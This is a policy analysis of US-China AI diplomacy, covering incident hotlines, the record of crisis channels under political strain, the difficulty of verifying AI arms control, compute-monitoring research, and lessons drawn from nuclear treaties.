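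The phrase "its models" is also ambiguous. Suppose criminals in a third country download an open model from a Chinese company and use it against an American hospital. No one in China is running the model, and the Chinese government may know less about the attack than the hospital does. The announced wording doesn't make clear whether China should send a warning or whether the United States could use the channel to ask for help.

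Even a known case would be hard to classify. After the Australian incident, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. If the database had been Chinese, an American official could have considered the incident too minor to report, while a Chinese official who discovered the intrusion first might have considered it an attack.

The governments had not said who would staff the channel either. Bessent and He could announce and supervise it, but they could not answer alerts around the clock. If the Treasury kept the channel, it would have to borrow most of the technical specialists from other agencies. Handing the channel to one of those agencies would make the warnings depend less directly on the officials who negotiate tariffs.

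Perhaps the most important gap is what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, welcomed the idea of a hotline but warned that it was unclear how either government could convince the other that an intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate. The government sending the alert might have to share technical records, shut down the agent or let the other side watch it do so, while the government receiving it might have to hold off retaliating until it had checked.

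## Does a separate channel survive a political crisis?

People who want a separate channel for AI argue that AI talks inside a contentious forum will stop whenever the forum does, as Rand feared would happen to nuclear diplomacy. Sceptics answer that rivals cut or ignore all their channels when relations break down, so it matters little where governments discuss AI. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, make the sceptics' case from the history of US-China military contacts. Washington and Beijing have negotiated a series of crisis lines since the 1990s, but China has rarely used them in a crisis.

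A channel can fail in a political crisis because officials stop meeting, or because they keep a phone line open but don't answer it. A dialogue on testing methods can resume a year later without losing much, but an alert about an AI agent inside a hospital's network is of little use if officials receive it a day late.

### Calls in a crisis

The United States and China set up a phone link between their presidents in 1998 and a defence phone link in 2008. In 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea, and China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Karson and Koh describe the calls after both events as unanswered, whereas Freeman and McFarland describe delays. If an AI agent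 were still spreading, a 12-hour delay might be almost as bad as no answer.

By 2001 Prueher had the telephone numbers he had once wanted, but they didn't help as he had expected. In 1997, when he commanded American forces in the Pacific, he told a Chinese naval officer that during the last Taiwan crisis "I remember wishing I had your telephone number", according to *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a report for Congress (Kan, 2014).

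The defence link took four years to negotiate after the United States formally proposed it. An American admiral first used it in May 2008, to discuss relief flights after an earthquake in Sichuan. But when Chinese ships harassed American surveillance ships in March 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not use the link. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Kimmel thinks an AI hotline could also go unused in a politically sensitive incident.

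The link did work in the autumn of 2020. China feared that Donald Trump would start a military crisis before the American election, and General Mark Milley used the link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Freeman and McFarland think China wanted to hear from the Americans in 2020 because it saw American military action as possibly imminent. In 2023 it had no comparable fear, and the call would have been about its own balloon.

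They also give two more general reasons for China's reluctance. Chinese leaders think crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks near China. And no Chinese official wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. If that is right, China could be slow to answer an AI alert even when it wanted the information.

### Dialogues that governments stopped

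The clearest test of whether a civilian subject protects a dialogue came in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight measures that China took in response. Three cancelled military meetings, and the other five suspended cooperation on illegal immigration, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drug control and climate change.

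The climate talks were the closest to what supporters of separation want for AI, because they had their own subject and it was a danger that both countries share. China suspended them on the same day that it cancelled talks between military commanders. The climate talks resumed after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali that November, and the military contacts resumed a year later. Civilian status may therefore shorten an interruption, but even three months would be serious for a channel meant to carry urgent warnings.

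The defence telephone link was not on China's list. Karson and Koh note that China never formally suspended it, but Austin and Milley still could not reach their counterparts during the visit, so an agreement can remain in force even when one side is unwilling to use it.

The dispute over Taiwan also interrupted nuclear diplomacy. In July 2024 China said it would hold off on a new round of arms control talks with the United States because Washington kept selling weapons to Taiwan (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). The two governments had held only one round, the previous November. China probably lost little by stopping, since it has long held that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first.

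Russia has gone further and rejected the principle of separation. In June 2023 the Biden administration offered it nuclear arms control talks "without preconditions", despite the war in Ukraine. *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2024) reports that the Kremlin's spokesperson at first called the American comments "important and positive". But in December the foreign ministry rejected the offer, citing NATO and Ukraine. In January 2024, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said he saw no basis even for discussing strategic stability with the United States.

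PIR Center's *Against Compartmentalization* (2023), an essay from a Russian think tank, defends this refusal. It argues that dividing security into separate subjects after the Cold War let NATO expand while the agreements Russia valued collapsed, so it describes Russia's offer as "a set lunch, not a choice of dishes from the menu". In this view, agreeing to discuss a subject separately is itself a concession to the government that wants to discuss only that subject.

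Even so, Russia kept some routine contacts. When it suspended the New START treaty in early 2023, it said it would still give notice of long-range missile launches under a 1988 agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. These notices help each country avoid mistaking a test for an attack. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that an American official expected them to continue but expected inspections and regular data exchanges to stop. However, a Russian deputy foreign minister would not say whether the 1988 agreement covered every test that New START had covered, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023).

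The PIR Center essay argues that Russia can safely refuse broader talks because the nuclear risk reduction centres still operate and the basic rules exist. This argument is awkward for supporters of modest AI channels, because a channel that works well could make it easier for governments to avoid harder negotiations.

| Year | Forum | Shock | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Call between presidents | NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Jiang refused the call for several days; China suspended military contacts | Freeman and McFarland |
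| 2001 | US ambassador's call to the Chinese foreign ministry | Collision of military aircraft | The ministry answered after 12 hours; the Pentagon later limited military contacts | Freeman and McFarland; Kan |
| 2020 | Defence telephone link | Chinese fear of an American attack | Milley got through and reassured his counterpart | Freeman and McFarland |
| 2022 | Three military meetings and five civilian areas, including climate | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China cancelled or suspended all eight | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
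| 2023 | Defence telephone link | US shooting down of a Chinese balloon | China refused the call | Freeman and McFarland |
| 2023 | New START and missile launch notices | War in Ukraine | Russia suspended the treaty but said it would continue launch notices | Arms Control Association |
| 2023–24 | Proposed US-Russia arms control talks | War in Ukraine | Russia refused to separate the subjects | Flatoff and Kimball |
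| 2024 | US-China nuclear arms control talks | US arms sales to Taiwan | China held off on the next round | Liang |

### The military maritime talks

One US-China dialogue has lasted, with gaps, for almost three decades. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, officers meet to discuss the safety of ships and aircraft that operate close to each other. Godek and Elmgren modeled their AI dialogue on these talks.

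Kan observes that the agreement only arranged meetings, with no rules for encounters at sea and no procedure for communicating in a crisis. That probably helped it last, because neither government had to give up anything to attend. The subject also stayed relevant, since American and Chinese ships kept operating near each other even when relations were poor.

The Americans had to work to keep the scope of the maritime safety talks narrow. China used the meetings to object to American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. In 2005 the two sides held a separate dialogue on such policy disputes, hoping to end an impasse in the safety talks. This didn't fully solve the problem, and no maritime meetings took place in 2007. When the officers met again in February 2008, the United States opposed a Chinese proposal to add policy differences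 to the agenda.

A longer gap came after Pelosi's visit. The officers had last met in December 2021 and did not meet again until April 2024, according to Clark's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. Military contacts restarted only after the two leaders agreed to resume them at their November 2023 summit in California. Unofficial talks helped prepare the restart. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, says the Americans used these talks to float ideas about the level and topics of renewed military talks before negotiating formally.

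The United States and China each sent 18 people to the April 2024 military talks in Hawaii. Each side presented cases in which it thought the other had acted dangerously, and the two then discussed them. Defense News' *US restarts third set of military-to-military talks with China* (2024) compares this to traffic school. An AI dialogue could review incidents in a similar way.

These talks deserve little credit for safer behaviour, though. The Pentagon counted 180 risky intercepts by Chinese ships and aircraft between 2021 and October 2023. Around American forces, the intercepts stopped in November 2023, the month of the summit and five months before the officers met. China's leaders could apparently have stopped them whenever they chose, so a lack of communication was probably not the main cause.

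Since then the talks have kept to their schedule. The two sides now hold two working-group meetings and a plenary each year, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, which sent a delegation to Qingdao in November 2024. Both rounds took place in 2025 despite months of trade tensions, according to StratNews Global. The latest known round was in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May 2026. The Chinese navy said the two sides used it to assess how they were implementing their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Jiang (2026), in *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication*.

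China suspended the nuclear talks because of the dispute over Taiwan, but the same dispute did not stop the Qingdao meeting four months later.

### What might explain survival

Karson and Koh, who prefer civilian hosts, accept that no US-China channel is immune to political shocks. The record only weakly supports their preference. Military officers ran the maritime talks that continued in 2024, while diplomats ran the nuclear talks that stopped. In 2001 the foreign ministry, a civilian body, kept the ambassador waiting. The best evidence for civilian hosts is that the climate talks resumed sooner, but that is a single case.

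Keeping a channel quiet seems a more promising way to protect it, because a government that wants to show its anger has to cancel something people have heard of. Freeman and McFarland point out that American and Chinese officials kept up quiet talks from the 1950s until 1971, although the two governments did not recognise each other and Eisenhower repeatedly threatened China with nuclear weapons. More recently, an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security has lasted seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, one of its American participants, credits mutual interest rather than trust. But unofficial talks involve no government commitments, so a government has less to gain by stopping them.

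The evidence is also hard to judge, because a quiet channel that fails may leave no public record. The official US-China AI channel is no longer obscure, because the two presidents announced it. It also depends on summits, which are themselves vulnerable to disputes. The AI dialogue came out of Trump's trip to Beijing, and in early 2026 China reportedly warned Washington that a large arms sale to Taiwan could derail that trip, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

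The maritime talks stopped in 2022 despite regular meetings, but those meetings may have made the talks easier to restart because both sides already knew the format. The official AI talks of May 2024 had no such routine and ended after one round, without any political crisis. Still, governments tend to keep up routines they find useful, so regular meetings may be a result of their interest in the talks rather than the reason the talks last.

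Equal need for the channel probably explains the most cases. Russia and the United States both want to avoid mistaking a missile test for an attack, and in 2020 China and the United States both wanted to prevent a war that neither was planning. The climate talks are the obvious exception, because they were suspended even though both countries face danger from climate change. But suspending them for a few months did neither country immediate harm, so a channel's survival may depend on urgent need and not just a shared long-term interest.

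This explanation is hard to test, because once a government has answered the phone, it's easy to conclude that it must have needed to. Governments can also disagree about whether they share a danger. At a maritime meeting in 2010, Chinese officers denied that a collision could be an accident and said any collision would be America's fault. China might say something similar about an American company's AI agent.

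These few cases can't show which explanation is right. Writers remember them because something dramatic happened, and nobody has a comparable list of tense moments when officials answered the phone. Several explanations also fit the same case. Missile launch notices, for example, are routine, attract little attention and help both sides. Most of the cases involve Chinese decisions, although the United States also suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989 and limited them after the 2001 collision.

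Designers of an AI channel could still prepare for an unanswered call. Freeman and McFarland favour Christian Ruhl's idea of a text-based hotline that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior Chinese official could then confirm receipt without committing the leadership to anything. Such a hotline might suit AI incidents better than it would have suited the balloon incident, when Austin wanted a conversation. If a message includes details of which networks an AI agent has entered and how to block it, engineers can use that information while their government decides whether to reply.

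## Can governments strike bargains over civilian technology that can be repurposed?

Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development on 8 September 2026, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the remark but still urges both governments to discuss slowing down. A government that pauses alone may lose its lead, so a pause would have to be mutual, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

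Arms control agreements were rare long before AI and still are, even though rivals could often reach the same balance of power for less money by agreeing on limits. The usual explanation is that each government fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a government that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in. It argues that governments often refuse inspections because the inspectors would learn too much.

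Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. It believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, and this failure contributed to the war of 2003.

### The least monitoring that works and the most that is safe

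Coe and Vaynman set two requirements for a deal. Let *p* be the probability that monitoring detects a violation. It has to be high enough that cheating doesn't pay. But it also has to be low enough that the inspecting government would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned about the other side. A deal with inspections is possible only if:

**lowest *p* that deters cheating ≤ highest *p* that is safe to allow**

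Governments can do without inspections if satellites and spies already detect violations well enough. Otherwise, whether they can reach a deal depends on what inspectors would see besides violations. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a strong temptation to cheat never rules out a deal by itself, because if inspections revealed only violations, governments could make them as thorough as needed.

This example uses made-up numbers and simpler arithmetic than Coe and Vaynman's model. Countries A and B agree to cap the computing power either may use to train a single AI model. B would gain 30 points from an undetected violation and lose 20 points if A caught it. If *p* is the probability that A catches a violation, B expects no net gain from cheating when the expected loss, 20*p*, is at least as large as the expected gain, 30(1 − *p*). A therefore needs at least a 60% chance of catching a violation.

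To get that chance, A has to send inspectors into B's data centres, where they will also learn about B's security and its companies' products. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 10 points to A, and breaking it to exploit this knowledge is worth 25*p*, which rises with *p* because closer inspection reveals more. B is safe only if 25*p* is at most 10, so *p* can be no higher than 0.4. The agreement needs a *p* of at least 0.6, so there is no deal.

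Either of two changes could make the agreement workable. Engineers might build a monitoring device that reports the size of a training run and little else. If this halved the value of what A learned, to 12.5*p*, B could safely allow a detection chance of up to 80%. Alternatively, the governments could limit an activity where cheating gains less. If a successful violation gained B only 10 points, a 33% chance of detection would deter it, and B could allow that even without the new device.

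An agreement that meets the condition when governments sign it may not meet it later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a mutual pause in frontier AI during which both countries keep adding chips. The more chips a cheating government has, the faster it can advance in secret and the less time its rival has to respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs what one of the governments gains from the pause.

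In Gan's main example, the pause can last 18.9 months. Halving the resources needed for monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling them makes the pause unworkable from the start. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes, so adding Coe and Vaynman's security requirement could shorten the pause.

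### Two scales for dual-use technology

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, but governments have managed to limit some of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two scales to explain why governments have limited some technologies and not others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to be greater for cheap technologies.

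The two scales correspond roughly to the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's condition. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, which raises the minimum level of monitoring that works. Widespread use of a technology lowers the maximum level that is safe, because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
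| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to an agreement. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | Inspections are risky but often unnecessary. Example: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Inspections are necessary but tolerable. Example: nuclear technology | "Dead zone", where most agreements fail. Example: cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 weapon technologies. Five fell into the dead zone, at least in recent decades, and governments reached an agreement on only one of them, biological weapons. That agreement has no means of verification.

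Their most detailed case from the dead zone is the failure to ban anti-satellite weapons. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence agencies were confident that they could recognise a bomb in orbit. The two superpowers could therefore agree, without asking for inspections, not to put bombs there.

In the 1970s crewed spaceflight turned to space stations, which could carry out many kinds of rendezvous in orbit. This made military uses harder to spot, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses were also starting to use satellites for many more purposes. When the Carter administration sought a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the shuttle civilian and refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that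 it was harmless.

In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons. Inspections might have helped, but the administration considered the risk of revealing information about American space systems unacceptable. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

Some scholars instead blame the collapse in relations at the end of 1979, but the satellite talks had stalled before then. In June of that year, the same two governments also signed an agreement limiting long-range missiles, which were easier to distinguish from civilian rockets. Technology is therefore a plausible part of the explanation. The wider results need more caution because Vaynman and Volpe did the grading of technologies themselves, mostly using just "high" or "low", so a borderline case could easily have been graded differently.

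### Where AI models, chips and weapons fall

AI models belong in the dead zone. An intelligence agency could immediately use a bank's model for finding software flaws, because both would run the same file. Copies cost almost nothing, so models spread quickly through the economy and the armed forces. An inspector who studied a model closely enough to know what it could do might also learn how to copy it or attack many products built on it.

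Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to fail for these reasons. But they say so briefly in their conclusion, and AI is not one of the technologies they graded.

They leave components such as microprocessors out of their data, so they don't classify AI chips either. By their criteria, chips also fall into the dead zone, because the same chip can train a chatbot or a targeting system, and one data centre may serve banks, universities and the army. But chips are physical objects, and large numbers of them need big buildings and a lot of electricity, so an outsider can find and count them more easily than files.

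With a cap on total computing power, inspectors also would not have to distinguish military from civilian use, because the cap would apply to both. This makes chips a more promising subject for an agreement than models. But the cap would restrict ordinary businesses too, so governments might find the agreement expensive.

AI-guided weapons are harder to classify, because the weapon and its guidance differ in how easy they are to distinguish. A cruise missile doesn't look like a civilian product, but a small armed drone may look like a civilian camera drone. Vaynman and Volpe rate drones as easy to distinguish until 2006 and hard to distinguish since then. The guidance is harder to judge than the missile or the drone, since an army could switch a weapon from human to software control with an update that doesn't change its appearance.

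Integration is also high, at least within the armed forces. An inspector who read the software could learn how the weapon recognises targets, and so how to fool it and others like it. Governments could count missiles much more easily than they could check a promise that a human approves each target. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 on human involvement in military operations is hard to check for the same reason.

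A narrower agreement might still work. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies both theories to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that governments could control the development of artificial superintelligence even if the balance between transparency and security isn't ideal. This fits the arithmetic above if governments believe that a secret superintelligence project could also harm the country running it, because they would then be less tempted to cheat.

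### The case for signing nothing

Sceptics argue that a binding agreement on AI would be worse than useless, because it would hold back only the side that kept it. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* describes two ways this could happen. A government can leave a treaty after the others have planned around its limits, as Japan did with the naval limits of the 1920s, or it can stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons.

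R Street thinks governments would be tempted to break an agreement on AI because doing so would be easy and hard to detect. Counting a model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, doesn't reliably measure what it can do. A research programme that kept to a treaty would also look the same as one that broke it.

The institute also objects to putting the Treasury in charge. It thinks a finance ministry should not set technical norms for AI safety, and it fears the talks will produce formal commitments because such commitments look good at a summit.

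Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and the physicist Michael Hochberg go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They expect China to exploit an agreement. U.S. law would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. China is also behind in models and chips, so an agreement that slowed everyone else would help it catch up.

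They don't think inspections could prevent this, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". (According to a footnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument.) They want the United States to deny China and its allies advanced chips, manufacturing tools and expertise, without seeking their cooperation.

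The argument about unequal enforcement is the strongest because it doesn't depend on how well anyone can inspect a model. Even if both governments sign in good faith, American companies can expect lawsuits and press investigations that their Chinese competitors may not face. However, Dodge and Hochberg's evidence that China intends to cheat is indirect, drawn mainly from China's record on trade agreements and from treaties that Germany and the Soviet Union broke.

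Their alternative, denying China the chips, would also be hard to enforce. They report that smugglers allegedly misstated the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and that Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. They treat these cases as proof that nobody could enforce an arms control agreement, but denial depends on controlling the same chips. If the United States learned to track chips well enough to keep them out of China, it would also have part of what it needs to verify a cap on computing power.

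Denial has the advantage that it can be useful even when it only partly works. An export control that stops half the chips still slows a rival down, but a treaty may leave the side that complies exposed if only half the violations are detected.

### What governments can agree on without trust

Even R Street accepts crisis channels and voluntary norms. An incident notification doesn't limit anything, so there is no compliance to check. A government warned about a runaway AI agent can search its own networks and ignore the warning if it finds nothing.

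Some trust still helps, because a false alarm could lead the government that receives it to shut down systems it needs, and a government that receives no warning can't be sure that nothing has happened. But neither a false alarm nor a missing warning gives a rival the kind of lasting advantage that a broken arms treaty can.

The Center for American Progress makes the broader claim that governments can negotiate seriously out of self-interest without trusting each other. It reasons that the Chinese Communist Party mainly wants to stay in power, and that a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. Beijing probably thinks its own companies are under control and worries more about an American company rushing out a new model. If so, Beijing has a selfish reason to want American safeguards to work.

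Its best example is research on keeping AI models under human control, which it recommends that both countries publish. If only the United States did so, Chinese developers could still use the results to make their models safer, which would benefit Americans too. Neither government would have to verify that the other was publishing everything, because each would benefit from publishing its own research.

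Both governments could prefer a mutual slowdown to a race, but each could still gain by advancing in secret. In Gan's model, both countries benefit from a pause, but racing is also a stable outcome. Shared interest can lead governments to negotiate a limit, but whether the limit lasts also depends on monitoring. The Center for American Progress didn't expect the September talks to produce a treaty. It proposed a hotline, a regular working group, and a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase it took from Chinese state television.

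Vaynman and Volpe also suggest getting around the problem by regulating what governments do with a technology instead of what they possess. For example, governments could promise not to use AI agents against hospitals. A hospital can see that it is under attack without inspecting anyone's data centre. But other governments can respond only after the damage, and they may not know who is responsible for a cyberattack.

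### Research on verification by 2026

Researchers have been looking for ways to monitor AI that reveal less. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says governments would have to stop anyone from acquiring enough computing power to break an agreement without coming under its controls, find any such computing power that already exists, and keep the computing power they control from escaping. All three tasks become harder if dangerous capabilities start to require less computing power, because more people could then break the agreement.

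Much of the work concerns data centres that governments have declared. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, outlines an approach in which governments would install simple verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides have checked. The separate centre could process confidential information without revealing it.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that governments could add quickly to existing data centres. Taps would monitor the network, and computers supplied by both sides would repeat some of the work to confirm that the chips had done what their owner declared. Each side would trust its own computers, and they would compare the results confidentially. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the paper partly as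 a way to find out where other researchers disagree.

Chips might also log and report their own activity, or carry a small second computer to do it, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods. The monitoring hardware would have to withstand tampering by a well-funded, expert government. MIRI treats secure chips as a research goal, partly because indirect methods are hard to protect against cheating as algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training across many sites.

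AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, finds that under past agreements, inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as governments that inspected each other. It suggests monitoring computing continuously and keeping visits to data centres as a backstop.

A ban on certain kinds of research would probably be harder to verify than a cap on chips, because a few people can develop a new idea without a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, including whistleblowers, automated reviews of code and sting operations. A government that values secrecy would presumably object strongly to some of these.

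Fujimoto and Benz note that inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could tell two types of missile apart by measuring neutrons. There is no comparable measurement for judging whether a particular AI model is dangerous, and methods for studying what happens inside models can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. The Oxford report expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI-guided weapons.

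By 2026 researchers had fairly detailed designs for checking how governments use large data centres, but much less for checking what a model might do. The designs are also for agreements that don't exist yet. A laboratory test could show that a device measures computing correctly, but not that China would allow an American device into its data centres or that the United States would allow a Chinese one.

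### What this means for the forum

Governments can exchange information in almost any forum. To run contact directories and hotlines, they need people who understand AI, but not the right to enter another country's data centres.

Limits on AI would require a right to inspect, trained inspectors, and monitoring equipment that both sides trust. Neither the Global Mechanism nor the US-China dialogue has any of these. Arms control diplomats know how to negotiate inspections, but they would need engineers to tell them what to inspect. Moving a proposed limit from one forum to another would not make it verifiable.

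Governments therefore don't have to solve verification before they choose a forum for warnings. They could also start testing equipment before they agree on any limit. Engineers from both countries could install a monitoring device in a data centre that contains nothing secret, try to fool it, and record what it reveals. Such a test might interest China as well, since Cai Cuihong objects to intrusive audits partly because of what auditors would see.

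## Which comparisons with earlier weapons treaties hold and which mislead

No government has agreed to let a rival inspect its AI, so people who propose inspections have to argue from experience with other technologies. Some want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. Others want a ban like the one on biological weapons, or more rules like those on cyberattacks. The comparison a government accepts will influence what it tries to negotiate and whom it sends to the talks.

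### How a comparison turns into advice

In *Beware of Munich*, Khong (2021) returns to an idea from *Analogies at War*, his book on how comparisons with earlier crises, including Munich and Korea, influenced American decisions on Vietnam in 1965. In his account, a leader who accepts a comparison with the past also accepts the answers that come with it: what kind of problem this is, how much is at stake, what to do about it, whether doing so is right, and how likely it is to succeed.

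While deciding whether to send a large army to Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson wrote himself a note: "To give in = another Munich." At Munich in 1938, Britain had let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and Johnson's generation concluded that giving way to a dictator leads to a bigger war. The comparison implied that an aggressor was testing American resolve, and that force was the remedy and could be expected to stop him. Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told Johnson that the cases were different, but Johnson did not listen.

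The remedy an analogy suggests might not have worked even in the original case. Khong points out that nobody knows whether a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler. Or the remedy may have worked, but only because of something the new case lacks. In Korea in 1950, the enemy was an army that had crossed a border, and other armies could push it back, but in South Vietnam many of the enemy's fighters already lived in the villages.

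The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that any reasoning by analogy can mislead, because two similar cases may differ in a way that matters, whether someone is choosing a restaurant for a date or deciding whether to invade Iraq. A seafood restaurant that one date loved is a bad choice for another who is allergic to fish. To judge whether an old treaty is a good model for AI, governments therefore need to know what made it work and whether AI has the same feature.

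### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Nuclear weapons are the most popular comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work that draws on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to give advice about AI. She then followed up reference lists. She left out works that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. That left 43, which she sorted by the problem they address:

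- the early years of a powerful new technology, including attempts to control the atomic bomb before and just after 1945;
- international security strategy, such as deterrence and races between rivals;
- international institutions and agreements, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA);
- safety regulation within one country, where researchers look at nuclear power stations and liability for accidents.

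Hatz argues that researchers compare AI with nuclear technology for several purposes that don't require a close match, in reply to critics who often say the two are too different. The comparison gives researchers a vocabulary for describing rivalry. It also makes radical ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

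This is a reasonable defence of the research, since a researcher who discovers a mismatch can publish it. It is a weaker defence of using the comparison in negotiations, because a government that discovers a mismatch halfway through the talks may already have sent the wrong people. The review also can't show how often the comparison misleads, since it only included works that draw lessons from nuclear history.

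Researchers disagree about which lessons to draw from this history. In Hatz's account, Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep fission research secret and found limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord looked at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI companies shouldn't count on secrecy to give them time for safety work. Zaidi and Dafoe thought secrecy could do harm by damaging the trust that cooperation needs. Several early studies focused on the 1940s, while more recent ones often cover inspections and treaties from later decades.

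### The Baruch Plan and international ownership

In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a US proposal that countries hand over their dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation, which would also control the raw materials. The plan relied on the technology still being young and confined to a few large state projects, and on a sense of crisis after the atomic bombings of Japan. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe think great powers could seriously discuss such an idea only because of that shock.

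AI lacks both features, because private companies already sell it to millions of customers and governments don't agree on how dangerous it is. The plan also failed, so nobody knows whether international ownership would have prevented an arms race.

The reasons the plan failed are more useful than the plan itself. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They conclude that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could raise the same objection to an American plan for shared control of computing power, even if the safety arguments were good.

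### Weighing uranium and counting chips

The IAEA's inspections, known as safeguards, rely on accounting. A plant operator records how much nuclear material comes in and goes out, and inspectors check what is there:

**missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then hold 90 kg. If inspectors find only 82 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as possibly enough for a bomb. (Real inspectors also have to allow for measurement errors.)

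The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails completely for trained AI models. Safeguards can detect theft because stolen material is missing from the inventory, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would show no loss.

Defenders of the nuclear comparison apply it to chips. An advanced chip can be in only one place at a time, and Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see an opportunity in the small number of companies in the supply chain. A government that knows how many chips a factory made and where it shipped them can account for them much as an inspector accounts for plutonium. Mauricio Baker, who studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification, thinks that focusing on hardware could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments develop the methods and institutions in advance. *Toward a Global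 Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts nuclear safeguards and inspections of the chemical industry among the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, modelled on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" offer, builds a political bargain on this idea. Participating countries would regulate the most capable models at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict supplies to countries that don't join.

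Sastry and colleagues see limits to their comparison of chips with uranium. Chips aren't radioactive, so a hidden stock of them is harder to detect than a hidden stock of uranium. And once someone releases a trained model, others can run it with far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it, whereas a country that learns of another's bomb still has to obtain the material for its own.

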